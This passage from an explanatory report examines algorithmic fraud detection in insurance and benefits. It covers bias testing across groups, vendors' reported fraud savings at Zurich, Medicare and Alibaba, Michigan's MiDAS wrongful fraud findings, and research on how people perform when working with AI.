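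American tax audits have shown a gap of this kind. Bloomberg Law reports research showing that an algorithm made the Internal Revenue Service three to five times as likely to audit Black taxpayers as others in some situations, such as when they claimed a tax credit for low earners. In 2023, the agency acknowledged that it had audited Black taxpayers disproportionately in some cases.

The share of honest claimants whom an insurer refers depends on the other measures:

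False referral rate = recall × b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision

Here b is the base rate of fraud. In the example, b and precision are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the difference in recall. If 4% of group B's claims were fraudulent, the insurer could have 30% precision and 22.5% recall in both groups and still refer 2.19% of honest claimants in group B, compared with 1.07% in group A. It could not make all three measures equal, so it would have to decide which one mattered most.

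Selection bias makes an insurer's own records poor evidence for defending a gap on the grounds that one group commits more fraud. To distinguish a 2% fraud rate from a 4% rate, the insurer would need to investigate about 1,160 randomly chosen claims in each group. At $800 each, that would cost about $1.9 million, more than the $1.2 million it now spends on all its investigations.

The insurer may be able to reduce the gap without catching less fraud. Suppose the 250 lowest-ranked referrals in group B include 50 frauds, while the next 250 claims in group A's ranking include 70. Moving those investigations to group A would find 20 more frauds and bring the false referral rates to 1.08% and 1.02%. If the next 250 claims in group A included only 30 frauds, narrowing the gap this way would mean finding 20 fewer frauds.

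### Whether reasons and human review correct the imbalance

A handler who sees "married outside of the Netherlands" among the reasons for a referral can object to it. If the screen shows only "marital status", or omits the factor because nobody can investigate it, the handler can't see the proxy. SHAP can also hide a proxy by splitting its effect among related features.

Even accurate reasons may not reveal the imbalance, because an investigator sees one claim at a time. Every referral in group B could have a sensible reason, such as a new policy, while similar claims in group A are not referred. The Dutch chief analytics officer warned that bias in the data could carry over into the explanations. Handlers and investigators would struggle to notice this bias because they don't see the training data or the claims the model didn't flag.

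Human review narrows the gap only if investigators reject more of group B's false referrals than of group A's. If they rejected 100 false referrals from group A and 450 from group B, 250 honest claimants in each group would still face an investigation. Investigators could also widen the gap. If they rejected 200 referrals from group A, including 20 frauds, and 300 from group B, including 40 frauds, they would investigate 170 honest claimants in group A and 440 in group B, about 2.6 times as many.

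In that case, 43% of the investigations in group A would find fraud, compared with 37% in group B. The difference would suggest that investigators open cases against members of group B on weaker evidence, although the mix of claims could also explain it.

People can be biased too. Williams's company, Connectors Realty, sued State Farm over his claim. Carrier Management (2019) reports that a judge allowed the discrimination claims to proceed because of what the adjuster had allegedly said about fraud on the South Side of Chicago. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024) describes a broader allegation that State Farm presumes claims from Black-majority postcodes in Illinois to be fraudulent. Another judge refused to rule for State Farm without a trial, but did not find that the allegation was true.

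Bias can be less obvious than this. Morley and colleagues observed that handlers in Britain sometimes dismissed warning signs because a customer had been with the company for a while. This could disadvantage recent immigrants and young people.

A flag from the software may also change how staff behave. Huskey and Wynn allege that State Farm employees treat flagged claimants with more suspicion and less courtesy. By contrast, the Dutch head of anti-fraud hoped that data and an ethical framework would reduce investigators' biases. An allegation and a manager's hope are not enough to show whether people and software correct or reinforce each other's biases.

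An insurer can check whether referrals burden some groups more by comparing the groups at each step, from the model's flag to the investigator's decision and the outcome. It could also give investigators old files with known outcomes and randomly vary the claimant's name and address. If investigators opened more cases under some names than others, the model could not be the cause.

### Testing without data on race

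Many insurers don't record customers' race or ethnicity, but Huskey and Wynn say they can still test for bias by census tract, a small area with official population figures, or by inferred demographics. They describe such testing as standard and inexpensive, though as plaintiffs they have an interest in saying so.

To test by area, the insurer compares referral rates between areas with different populations. In the example, suppose group B makes up 80% of claimants in some areas and 20% in others. The insurer would refer about 1.29% of honest claimants in the first set of areas and 0.86% in the second. The ratio between the areas is 1.5, which is lower than the true ratio of 2 between the groups because both sets of areas contain members of both groups.

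The insurer can correct for this by dividing the difference of 0.43 percentage points by 0.6, the difference in group B's share of the population. This gives the true gap between the groups, about 0.7 points. The correction works only if the insurer treats members of the same group alike wherever they live. If the model raises scores in certain neighbourhoods, the calculation can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the area.

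To infer demographics, software estimates the probability that each person belongs to a group, for example from their name and address, and the insurer weights its comparison by those probabilities. The estimates will be wrong for many people, such as those who changed their name when they married. The estimates are also sensitive information, so the insurer should keep them out of the fraud model and away from the staff who handle claims.

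A survey lets claimants state their own race, but it must be large to detect differences in fraud investigations. Among 151 honest members of group B, the insurer would have investigated only about two. Detecting the gap between investigation rates of 0.71% and 1.43% would take roughly 3,300 honest claimants from each group. A survey the size of YouGov's is too small for that, though it can show differences in more common burdens such as paperwork.

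Whichever method it uses, the insurer should compare similar claims, which would answer State Farm's objection that the survey may not have controlled for other differences. Adjusting for the type and size of the damage makes sense. But if earlier fraud referrals were themselves biased, adjusting for them could hide the bias the insurer is looking for.

Some checks don't need any information about groups. The insurer can read every value each field can take, which would have been enough to spot "married outside of the Netherlands". It can then replace that value with "married", score the same claims again and count how many fall below the referral threshold. If many do, the field was affecting who got investigated.

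Bailey reports that nearly a third of the health insurers in a survey by American state regulators didn't regularly test their models for bias or discrimination. Insurers that find a gap between groups may be able to reduce it without new data. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who led the research on tax audits, told Bloomberg Law that different modelling choices can produce larger or smaller disparities from the same training data. An insurer could therefore train several models, discard those that find too little fraud, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap.

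## What insurers report after introducing these tools

Insurers and software firms often announce how much fraud they found after introducing a new tool. These totals are usually large, but they can rise for reasons unrelated to the tool. To judge one, a reader needs to know what the firm counted, which earlier period it chose for comparison, and whether anyone outside the firm checked the figures.

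### Zurich UK and Quantexa

In October 2025, Zurich UK began using software from the analytics firm Quantexa to check claims as they arrive. According to Zurich UK's *Zurich strengthens its fraud defences with real-time AI, connecting industry-wide claims data* (2025), the software identifies the people, addresses, businesses and solicitors connected with a claim. It looks for them in other insurers' claims, the industry's register of fraudsters and company records. The claim handler sees a diagram of the links, a guidance rating and risk scenarios, then decides whether to refer the claim.

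About a year later, Hughes (2026) reported in *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* that detection had increased by around 20% across motor and casualty claims, the latter being for injuries from accidents such as slips and trips. TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reports that Zurich found £17.9 million of its £109.3 million of detected fraud using advanced analytics and AI.

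The totals for each type of claim help make sense of these results. Zurich UK's *Zurich detected £260,000 worth of bogus insurance claims every day* (2025) gives the 2024 figures, and Simms's *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Type of claim | Fraud detected in 2024 | Fraud detected in the year to September 2026 | Change in value | Change in number |
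|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty | £61.1m (1,996 claims) | £61.6m (2,380 claims) | +1% | +19% |
| Motor | £14.3m (990 claims) | £28.1m (1,027 claims) | +97% | +4% |
| Property | £19.4m (1,063 claims) | £19.6m (951 claims) | +1% | −11% |
| All | £94.8m (4,049 claims) | £109.3m (4,359 claims) | +15% | +8% |

Motor and casualty fraud together rose from £75.4 million to £89.7 million, or 19%, so the reported 20% may be the change between the two periods. But £17.9 million is also 20% of £89.7 million, so the 20% could instead be the share of fraud that Zurich credits to analytics. If Zurich would have missed all £17.9 million without the software, and all of it was in these two lines, the software raised detection by about 25%.

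Almost all of the increase in value came from motor claims, although Zurich found only 37 more fraudulent motor claims. The average motor fraud nearly doubled, from about £14,400 to £27,400. Zurich may have uncovered some expensive groups of linked claims, which the software is meant to find, or fraudsters may have claimed more money. In casualty, Zurich found 384 more fraudulent claims, but the total value of fraud barely changed.

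Simms describes the later period as 12 months but dates it from September 2025 to 30 September 2026. If Zurich started counting on 1 September, the period lasted 13 months, and the total would equal about £101 million a year, only 6% more than in 2024.

TechRadar compares the 4,359 claims with 3,562 in 2022, a rise of 22%, but Zurich UK's *Property insurance fraud leaps by a third* (2023) puts the 2022 figure at 3,460. Either way, 2022 is a poor baseline for judging software that went live in late 2025.

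### What Zurich was finding already

Zurich's total was growing quickly before it adopted Quantexa. Zurich UK's *Fraudulent property insurance claims almost double in just two years* reports a rise from £71.5 million in 2022 to £78.5 million in 2023. The total then rose by 21% to £94.8 million in 2024, making average growth about 15% a year. At that rate, it would have reached about £121 million in the latest period, whose midpoint is about 21 months after the middle of 2024. Zurich reported £109.3 million. Two years of growth are a poor basis for a forecast, so the lower figure doesn't show that the software failed, but the total alone is no evidence that it helped.

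Other insurers also reported more fraud by value. LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’* gives figures from the Association of British Insurers, whose members detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, although the number of cases fell by 2.7%. Zurich's total grew by about the same percentage between its two periods as the market's did in one year.

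Zurich detected more frauds while the market as a whole detected fewer, which is better evidence for the software. But Zurich may also have sold more policies, and many of its competitors use similar tools.

Celent's *Real-Time Claims Fraud Detection* (2026), an award summary based on information from Zurich, comes closer to measuring what the software added. It credits the software with £4 million of "net-new" fraud in its first nine weeks and about twice the "fraud indemnity impact" of the previous system. If "net-new" means fraud that the old system would have missed, it is the right thing to measure. But Zurich would have to run both systems on the same claims to know what the old one would have missed, and the summary doesn't mention such a test.

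At the pace of those nine weeks, Zurich would have found about £23 million in a year rather than £17.9 million. The pace seems to have slowed, which may be because a new system finds long-running schemes first. If £17.9 million is about twice what the old system would have found, replacing it gained Zurich about £9 million.

### Alerts and referrals are not proven fraud

CLARA Analytics, which sells software to insurers, tested an anomaly detection model on 2,867 American property and casualty claims from 2020 to 2024. Claims Journal reports that the model marked 9% of open claims as strong candidates for a special investigation unit and could do so two weeks after the first notice of loss. The marked claims closely matched those that handlers later referred.

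This shows that the model can predict which claims handlers will find suspicious, but not whether those suspicions are correct. If handlers wrongly refer many claims from one medical provider, a model that flags the same claims earlier will send honest claimants to an investigator sooner. Close agreement with handlers also gives little reason to think the model finds fraud that they miss. CLARA could test whether it does by investigating some of the claims that only the model flagged.

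Speed helps if the flagged claims prove fraudulent, because the insurer can stop paying sooner. An injury claim may involve months of treatment bills, so a justified referral in week two could save much more than one in week ten. But 9% of open claims is a lot to investigate, compared with about 0.1% of claims at the Norwegian insurer Fremtind.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has a tool called ClaimsGenAI. PYMNTS reports that in its first year it produced more than 1,000 fraud alerts and hundreds of recovery opportunities that human adjusters had missed. The alerts would amount to about 200 frauds if 20% were correct, but only about 20 if 2% were. The recovery opportunities may be worth more, but they need not involve fraud by the claimant, since an insurer can also recover money from, for example, whoever caused the loss.

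Publicity can make investigated claims sound like confirmed fraud. SymphonyAI, whose network software Zurich used earlier, advertises "500 new frauds worth £5m". The text below that headline describes over 500 claims that Zurich had "identified and investigated", and an investigated claim may turn out to be honest.

ITWeb's *Veritas thwarts R100m in fraudulent insurance claims* reports that Veritas, a platform from the South African vendor XTND, scored more than 150,000 claims in 2026, flagged more than 10,000 and helped to uncover more than 2,100 frauds. If insurers investigated every flagged claim, about 21% of the investigations found fraud and roughly 7,900 did not. XTND doesn't estimate how many of the frauds insurers would have found without Veritas.

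In one of its cases, four insurers each received a R50,000 funeral claim for the same woman between 26 August and 2 September. She had died in Mozambique years earlier, and someone had registered her death again in South Africa. Each claim looked ordinary on its own, but Veritas connected all four with a doctor and a funeral parlour linked to 25 other claims. XTND says its investigators obtained admissions from three people, and the insurers refused the claims. A single insurer could hardly have seen this pattern in its own records, so the insurers probably needed the platform to find it.

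### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

The results from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, have been checked more closely. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Fraud Prevention System in 2011. The system analyses claims from doctors, suppliers and other providers and sends leads about suspicious ones to human investigators at outside contractors. A lead usually concerns a pattern across many bills, so it gives investigators more information than a single car claim would.

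Congress required the health department's inspector general to certify the savings for the first three years.

| Year of operation | Savings identified | Savings certified | Certified return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $115.4 million | None | None |
| Second | $210.7 million | $54.2 million | $1.34 |
| Third | $454 million | $133.2 million | $2.84 |

The inspector general did not certify the first year's figure because of inconsistent data and doubtful assumptions. CMS also counted 536 new investigations that began with the system's leads and 511 existing investigations to which the system had added information. Investigators already suspected the providers in the existing investigations, so they might have recovered some of that money without the system.

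In the next two years, the certified amount, meaning the savings Medicare could expect to recover or avoid paying, was only 26% and 29% of the identified savings. A demand for repayment may bring in nothing if the provider has closed or spent the money. The gap is probably smaller for an insurer that refuses a fraudulent claim before paying it. Even so, the Medicare figures show that savings can be much smaller than the headline total once an auditor checks what happened to the money.

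In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS had not connected the system to the one that pays claims, so the system could not stop suspicious payments while investigators looked into them. CMS had also not set measurable targets for judging whether the system worked.

In 2017 the GAO reported more progress. About a fifth of the contractors' investigations in 2015 and 2016 had started with the system's leads. The system helped contractors identify suspicious providers sooner, but generally did not make the investigations themselves faster. It had also begun to deny some claims automatically, about 324,000 worth $20.4 million in fiscal year 2016. Those savings came from payment rules, not from investigators acting on leads, so they should be counted separately.

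CMS introduced a second version of the system in 2017. The law required yearly certification of the savings for only the first three years, so later figures have not had to pass that check. Some of the certified savings would have occurred without the system, because complaints and older methods would have led investigators to some of the same providers.

### Other reasons a total can rise

An insurer can report more fraud because it has grown. LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025* describes a record total from more than 18,400 suspect claims. However, Aviva bought Direct Line in July 2025, and this was the first year its figures included Direct Line's brands. Part of the increase over Aviva's previous record therefore reflects the acquisition rather than better detection.

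Hiring investigators can have the same effect. The invented insurer from earlier sections would find 13% more fraud with the same model if it hired enough people to investigate 2,000 claims instead of 1,500. If it installed new software in the same year, it might credit the software with the increase.

Investigating more claims doesn't always increase the value of fraud detected. Insurance Age's *Ecclesiastical uncovers £3m of fraudulent claims, down on 2024* reports that Ecclesiastical, a British insurer, investigated over 280 suspected frauds in 2025, 20% more than the year before, but the value it detected fell from more than £4 million to £3 million. With so few cases, one or two large claims can change the total more than better detection does.

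Insurers also tend to change several things at once. Clearspeed (2026), which sells software that looks for signs of risk in people's voices, says without giving figures that a pilot at the insurer Ageas UK increased fraud detection and withdrawn claims. Ageas had set up a centre in 2024 to coordinate its fraud work, which could also have improved detection. Some of the withdrawn claims may have been honest. Cueto, in *Sedgwick saved clients £41m amid AI fraud surge*, reports that savings at the claims firm Sedgwick rose by 11% in 2025 through AI tools and human expertise combined, so the contribution of each is unknown.

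"Savings" can mean money an insurer keeps by refusing a claim or money it recovers after paying one. FF News' *Allianz UK Prevents Record Level of Fraud* describes nearly £174 million as saved in 2025, but also uses the words "recouping" and "recovered".

Counting the whole amount claimed can also overstate the benefit. Suppose a policyholder claims £10,000 for damage that cost £6,000, and the insurer spends £800 investigating and then pays the £6,000. It has saved £3,200, not £10,000. If it lawfully refuses the entire claim because of the fraud, it saves £9,200. The difference matters because exaggerated losses were the most common type of fraud in the British industry figures for 2025, with 26,900 cases.

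### Scores, reasons and time saved

None of these results separates the effect of the score from the effect of the reasons. Zurich's handlers see the rating, the risk scenarios and the links together, and the software also gave them information from more sources. Any improvement could come from the extra data, a better ranking or the way the screen presents the evidence. Zurich could measure what the links contribute by hiding them on a random half of claims while still showing the rating. The Medicare audits likewise credited savings to the system as a whole.

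Shift Technology (2026) says its software will give the British insurer Covéa "explainable risk signals" for claims and other decisions. The only result in the announcement is that the software paid for itself within three months in underwriting, where an insurer decides whom to cover and at what price.

The closest result comes from another part of the Zurich group, Zurich Switzerland. Neo4j, a database company, says the insurer saves 50,000 hours a year by showing fraud investigators the connections around a case. Zurich Switzerland processes 500,000 claims a year, so the saving is six minutes per claim, or the working time of about 28 full-time employees at 1,800 hours each. These connections are reasons an investigator can check, so the figure is relevant to whether reasons help, but it doesn't measure the quality of decisions. In one of the payment-fraud experiments, analysts also worked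 faster when they saw a score, but they made more mistakes.

One of the Dutch insurers studied by van den Berg and colleagues expected manual checks to become four times as efficient. That could mean finding the same amount of fraud with a quarter of the checks, or four times as much fraud with the same number. This was a forecast, so it isn't evidence that the tool worked.

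## Decision support compared with full automation

The results in the previous section compare a new tool with an insurer's older methods, so they don't show whether the insurer would have done better with full automation. No published study appears to have compared insurance investigators with an automatic system on the same claims. The nearest evidence comes from public benefits, experiments on other tasks and a very cheap kind of insurance.

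### What automation would save

Each investigation at the invented insurer costs $800. Software can decide a claim in seconds for almost nothing, and it doesn't build up a backlog after a storm. If the software approves an honest driver's claim, she gets her money the same day instead of waiting weeks for an investigator.

Software also gives identical claims the same score whoever is on duty, whereas pairs of professional analysts in one payment-fraud experiment agreed only 63% of the time when they saw the score without reasons. An insurer can test software more thoroughly than it can test staff, for instance by changing one field in all of last year's claims and rescoring them.

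Human review can also make decisions less accurate than the AI's own predictions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. The predictions helped participants, but they would have done better by always following them. If investigators reject good referrals in the same way, the insurer is paying for reviews that make its choice of claims to investigate less accurate.

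### What an investigator can add

Participants in the hotel experiment couldn't phone the hotel, but an investigator can obtain evidence that didn't exist when the model scored the claim. The investigator can phone the garage, inspect the car or ask the driver why two dates don't match.

Software could take over some of this work, such as checking an invoice number against a garage's records. That would narrow the investigator's advantage, but software that can gather evidence may not weigh it well. On simulated payments, Sharma's language-model agent retrieved its own evidence but did no better than a simple cut-off on the fraud score.

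A fully automated system may miss new kinds of fraud, because a model trained on past cases may give them low scores and no handler is there to notice that something doesn't fit. Full automation also leaves the insurer without investigators' findings to use as training labels. If it refuses claims without investigating them, it learns which ones were honest only when claimants contest the refusal, so it will label everyone who gave up as a fraudster when it trains its next model.

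A person who makes the decision can also explain it and change it. This matters legally, because European law restricts fully automated refusals, and practically, because a claimant can tell an investigator things that the form has no field for. The benefit disappears if the investigator has no real power to depart from the score and is there mainly to take the blame.

An investigator with a bad habit may mishandle dozens of cases a year, and a colleague may notice, but a faulty rule in an automatic system affects every claim that meets its conditions until someone switches it off.

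### When refusing without an investigation would pay

The invented insurer refers 1,500 claims, of which 450 are fraudulent and 1,050 are honest. If it refused all 1,500 automatically, it would save $1.2 million in investigation costs. It would also keep the money it owed to 1,050 honest people, but that is not a gain, because the insurer would only be moving a loss onto customers it had promised to pay.

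Automatic refusal does more harm than good if the average wrongful refusal costs the claimant and insurer together more than about $1,143 ($1.2 million divided by 1,050). Investigations also harm honest claimants by delaying their claims. Counting that harm at the earlier figure of $150 per delay raises the break-even point to about $1,293.

The value of automatic refusal depends heavily on how many honest claimants appeal. Suppose that those who appeal always win, at a total cost of $1,000 each for the appeal and the delay, and that those who give up each lose a $6,000 claim. Automatic refusal then costs more than it saves if more than about 6% of honest claimants give up, or roughly 60 of the 1,050.

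Refusing everything the model flags is a crude form of automation, though. A better system would pay, investigate or refuse each claim according to its chance of fraud. The table shows the expected cost of each choice for a $6,000 claim, assuming that investigators always discover the truth and that a wrongful refusal costs $6,000.

| Chance of fraud | Pay at once | Investigate | Refuse at once |
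|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 | $800 | $5,700 |
| 30% | $1,800 | $800 | $4,200 |
| 90% | $5,400 | $800 | $600 |

Investigating is cheapest when the chance of fraud is between 13.3% and 86.7%. Outside that range, the insurer would in theory save money by deciding without an investigation. The upper limit rises to 93.3% if a wrongful refusal costs $12,000, which is plausible for a driver who loses work without her van. The limit falls to about 72% if investigators miss one fraud in five, because an investigation is then worth less.

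The online retailer in the payment-fraud experiments already divides its decisions this way. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the retailer's software approved the 82.1% of purchases with the lowest scores and rejected the 3.2% with the highest. A rejected shopper can often pay with another card, so the retailer can justify rejecting people on weaker evidence than an insurer can.

Probably few insurance claims belong in the top range. Dionne and colleagues calculated that 57.8% of investigations would find fraud under the best investigation policy for a large European car insurer. The rate would be higher for some combinations of warning signs, but an insurer would need reliable probabilities for those particular claims before refusing them without human review.

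### Fraud findings with and without staff in Michigan

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from public benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by claimants. The system made some fraud findings alone and passed other cases to staff, and the state later reviewed both kinds.

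The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* explains how MiDAS reached a finding:

1. It compared what employers reported with what people had told the agency, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post.
3. If she didn't reply in time, it recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers also counted as intentional fraud, even if she had indicated that she made a mistake.
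4. It sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, it moved on to collection, which could mean taking her tax refunds and part of her wages.

The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed decision rules, known as logic trees, that the agency had written, and did not compute a fraud score like the ones insurers use. It could not judge whether anyone had meant to deceive.

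Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped receiving benefits almost a year before the agency opened a fraud case against her in May 2014. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She says she never saw the questionnaire, although she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380.

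The results of the state's final review appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the program had started the case | 22,589 | 44% |

Some sources cite a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

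In most of the reversed cases, people had received more money than they were entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had often detected a real discrepancy but wrongly attributed it to fraud. The distinction between error and fraud also matters in insurance, where a claimant who lists the wrong purchase date may have made an honest mistake.

### Why the two groups in Michigan may differ

Involving staff may not be what halved the error rate, because cases were not randomly assigned to the computer or to staff, and the two sets of cases may have differed.

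For example, a larger share of the computer's cases may have involved people who never answered the questionnaire. Suppose the review reversed 90% of findings against people who hadn't replied and 40% of the others, whether the computer or an investigator had made them. If 90% of the computer's cases and 8% of the investigators' involved no reply, the reversal rates would be 85% and 44%, as in the table. These proportions are invented, but they show that the mix of cases could account for the whole gap.

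The age of the cases may also have mattered. Government Technology reports that the computer-only decisions went back to 2007, and that older cases were more complicated partly because they relied on data converted from an earlier system. The review also left out 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal, and people may have appealed one kind of finding more often than the other.

Staff involvement didn't always mean independent judgement either. According to the District Court, employees could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as MiDAS. An examiner who follows a rule that treats silence as fraud will reach the same answer as the program. In some cases, the records didn't make clear who had made the decision. A witness for the agency said that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log marked each step "batch", the label for an automatic change,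 and the steps took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The 44% reversal rate is therefore as instructive as the 85% rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave the reasons for it in an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period.

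For example, a woman might earn $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other nine. Averaging her earnings over the quarter gives her $200 of wages in every week, so the computer wrongly flags her for hiding nine weeks of earnings. An investigator who accepts the averaged figures will also wrongly find fraud.

Without the cases that the agency reversed for this reason, the reversal rate in the interim review would have been about 20%. This one policy led to more reversals than all the other faults together. Some of these people may have concealed earnings, since the agency reversed the finding whenever the employer didn't supply a weekly breakdown.

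The interim report also gives some support for human contact. In 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something the agency hadn't known.

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But it also proposed sending a case to a manager for approval whenever the examiner disagreed with the system. This would have weakened the check by making it easier to agree than to disagree. CSG wanted staff to become less reluctant to find fraud, and it also recommended averaging wages.

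### How the Michigan cases ended

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its director at the time said staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The following month, the federal Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not determine fraud. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. Michigan has since passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

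In an early federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review its findings. A later state court case concerned compensation. One of the plaintiffs, Grant Bauserman, had protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. The agency later accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits and had misled nobody, and it returned the money.

In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people in Bauserman's position could seek damages from the state for the alleged violation of their right to due process. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. The parties announced a $20 million settlement three months later, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that it received final approval in January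 2024. The settlement included about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), so the average was roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

Cahoo and three other plaintiffs were less successful against individual officials. In 2023, a federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like these were unlawful, but it did not decide whether they were (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). Each of the four plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money.

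The litigation also shows how hard it can be to hold someone responsible for an automated decision. The agency wrote the rules, one contractor coded them, and another advised on policy and managed the project. Both contractors argued that they had not caused the plaintiffs' injuries.

### Postage claims at Alibaba

Automation seems to have worked better for return-freight insurance on Alibaba's shopping sites. This insurance pays the postage when a buyer returns an unwanted item. Fraudsters arrange discounts with delivery firms and then claim the full price. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Ant Financial, Alibaba's financial affiliate, built to find the accounts responsible.

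The system links accounts that have logged in from the same device, because organised fraudsters tend to share devices. A neural network combines these links with 50 features of each account, such as its number of claims in the past month. The system reclassifies accounts every day without any human decision. Once a month, an insurance professional examines 300 accounts drawn at random from those the system has labelled fraudulent.

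Liang and colleagues report precision above 80%. At 80%, one flagged account in five is honest. A sample of 300 is large enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. They also report that the system covers 44% more suspicious accounts than the rules it replaced.

The 44% is harder to interpret. The researchers added the accounts that only the new model flagged to those that the rules had flagged, then divided the total by the number that the rules had flagged. The measure therefore counts extra suspicions rather than proven frauds.

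Suppose the rules flagged 1,000 accounts, all fraudulent, and the model flagged those and 440 more. If 80% of the model's 1,440 flags were correct, 1,152 accounts would be fraudulent, including only 152 of the 440 new ones, or 35%. The monthly check could detect this lower precision if the professional recorded which accounts were new. She would also have to examine some unflagged accounts to find out what the system misses. The model learned from labels that the old rules produced, so it may miss the same kinds of fraud they did.

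### Why small, uniform claims suit automation

Suppose a postage claim is worth $2. Even a five-minute check would cost more than the claim, so a person can't sensibly review each one. If the system wrongly refused 1,050 of these claims, buyers would lose $2,100 in total. Wrongly refusing 1,050 claims of $6,000 would cost honest customers $6.3 million. An insurer can tolerate 80% precision for the postage claims but not for the $6,000 claims.

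The claims also resemble one another, and most of the relevant evidence is already in the platform's records. Alibaba can see what a buyer ordered and which device she used, whereas a car insurer has to find out how a crash happened. Faults are easier to detect early when there are many similar claims. If precision fell from 80% to 60%, the next monthly sample would contain about 120 honest accounts instead of 60.

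Mistakes can do harm even when the amounts are small, because the system labels accounts, not single claims, and an honest buyer could have every return refused. Liang and colleagues don't describe what happens to a flagged account or whether its owner can object. They report that the most valuable features came from shopping history and that they were confident a user who had spent a lot in the past year was not a fraudster, which leaves an honest customer who spends little with less evidence in their favor.

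The savings were also modest, at just over $10,000 a month. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *InfDetect*, report savings of tens of thousands of dollars a day from a broader system that covers several kinds of e-commerce insurance, with millions of new policies daily. They note that staff may have to explain why the company rejected a claim for some of these products, and they often use models such as decision trees for this reason. An insurer may therefore still need to give reasons when software makes most of the decisions.

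### Experiments on people working with AI

Experiments in other fields can show whether people usually improve on a machine's judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean that accuracy was about 2.3 points lower.

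Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with newer studies, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results.

| How people with AI performed | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both analyses found that AI helps people, but that people with AI do worse on average than whichever of the two does better alone. The first row is relevant to an insurer that wants to know whether a fraud score improves its investigators' work, and the second to one that is thinking of removing either the score or the investigators.

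The average combines very different results from different tasks. In the 2024 analysis, when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), as with the hotel reviews. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In a bird identification test, for example, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

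For fraud claims, that would favour splitting the work. A model can compare thousands of claims, so it is probably better than a handler at choosing which ones deserve a closer look. An investigator with new evidence is probably better than the model at deciding whether a claim is fraudulent. Only three of the 106 experiments split a task this way, assigning separate parts to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the researchers warn that this part was exploratory and can't establish causes.

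The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI that gave an explanation helped people more, though this is again an exploratory result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the 2024 data, suggests that explanations and feedback on outcomes could help people learn to work with AI. The British claim handlers whom Morley and colleagues observed rarely received such feedback.

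There are several reasons not to treat the negative averages as a verdict against investigators:

- The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, which rules out most fraud scores.
- Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.
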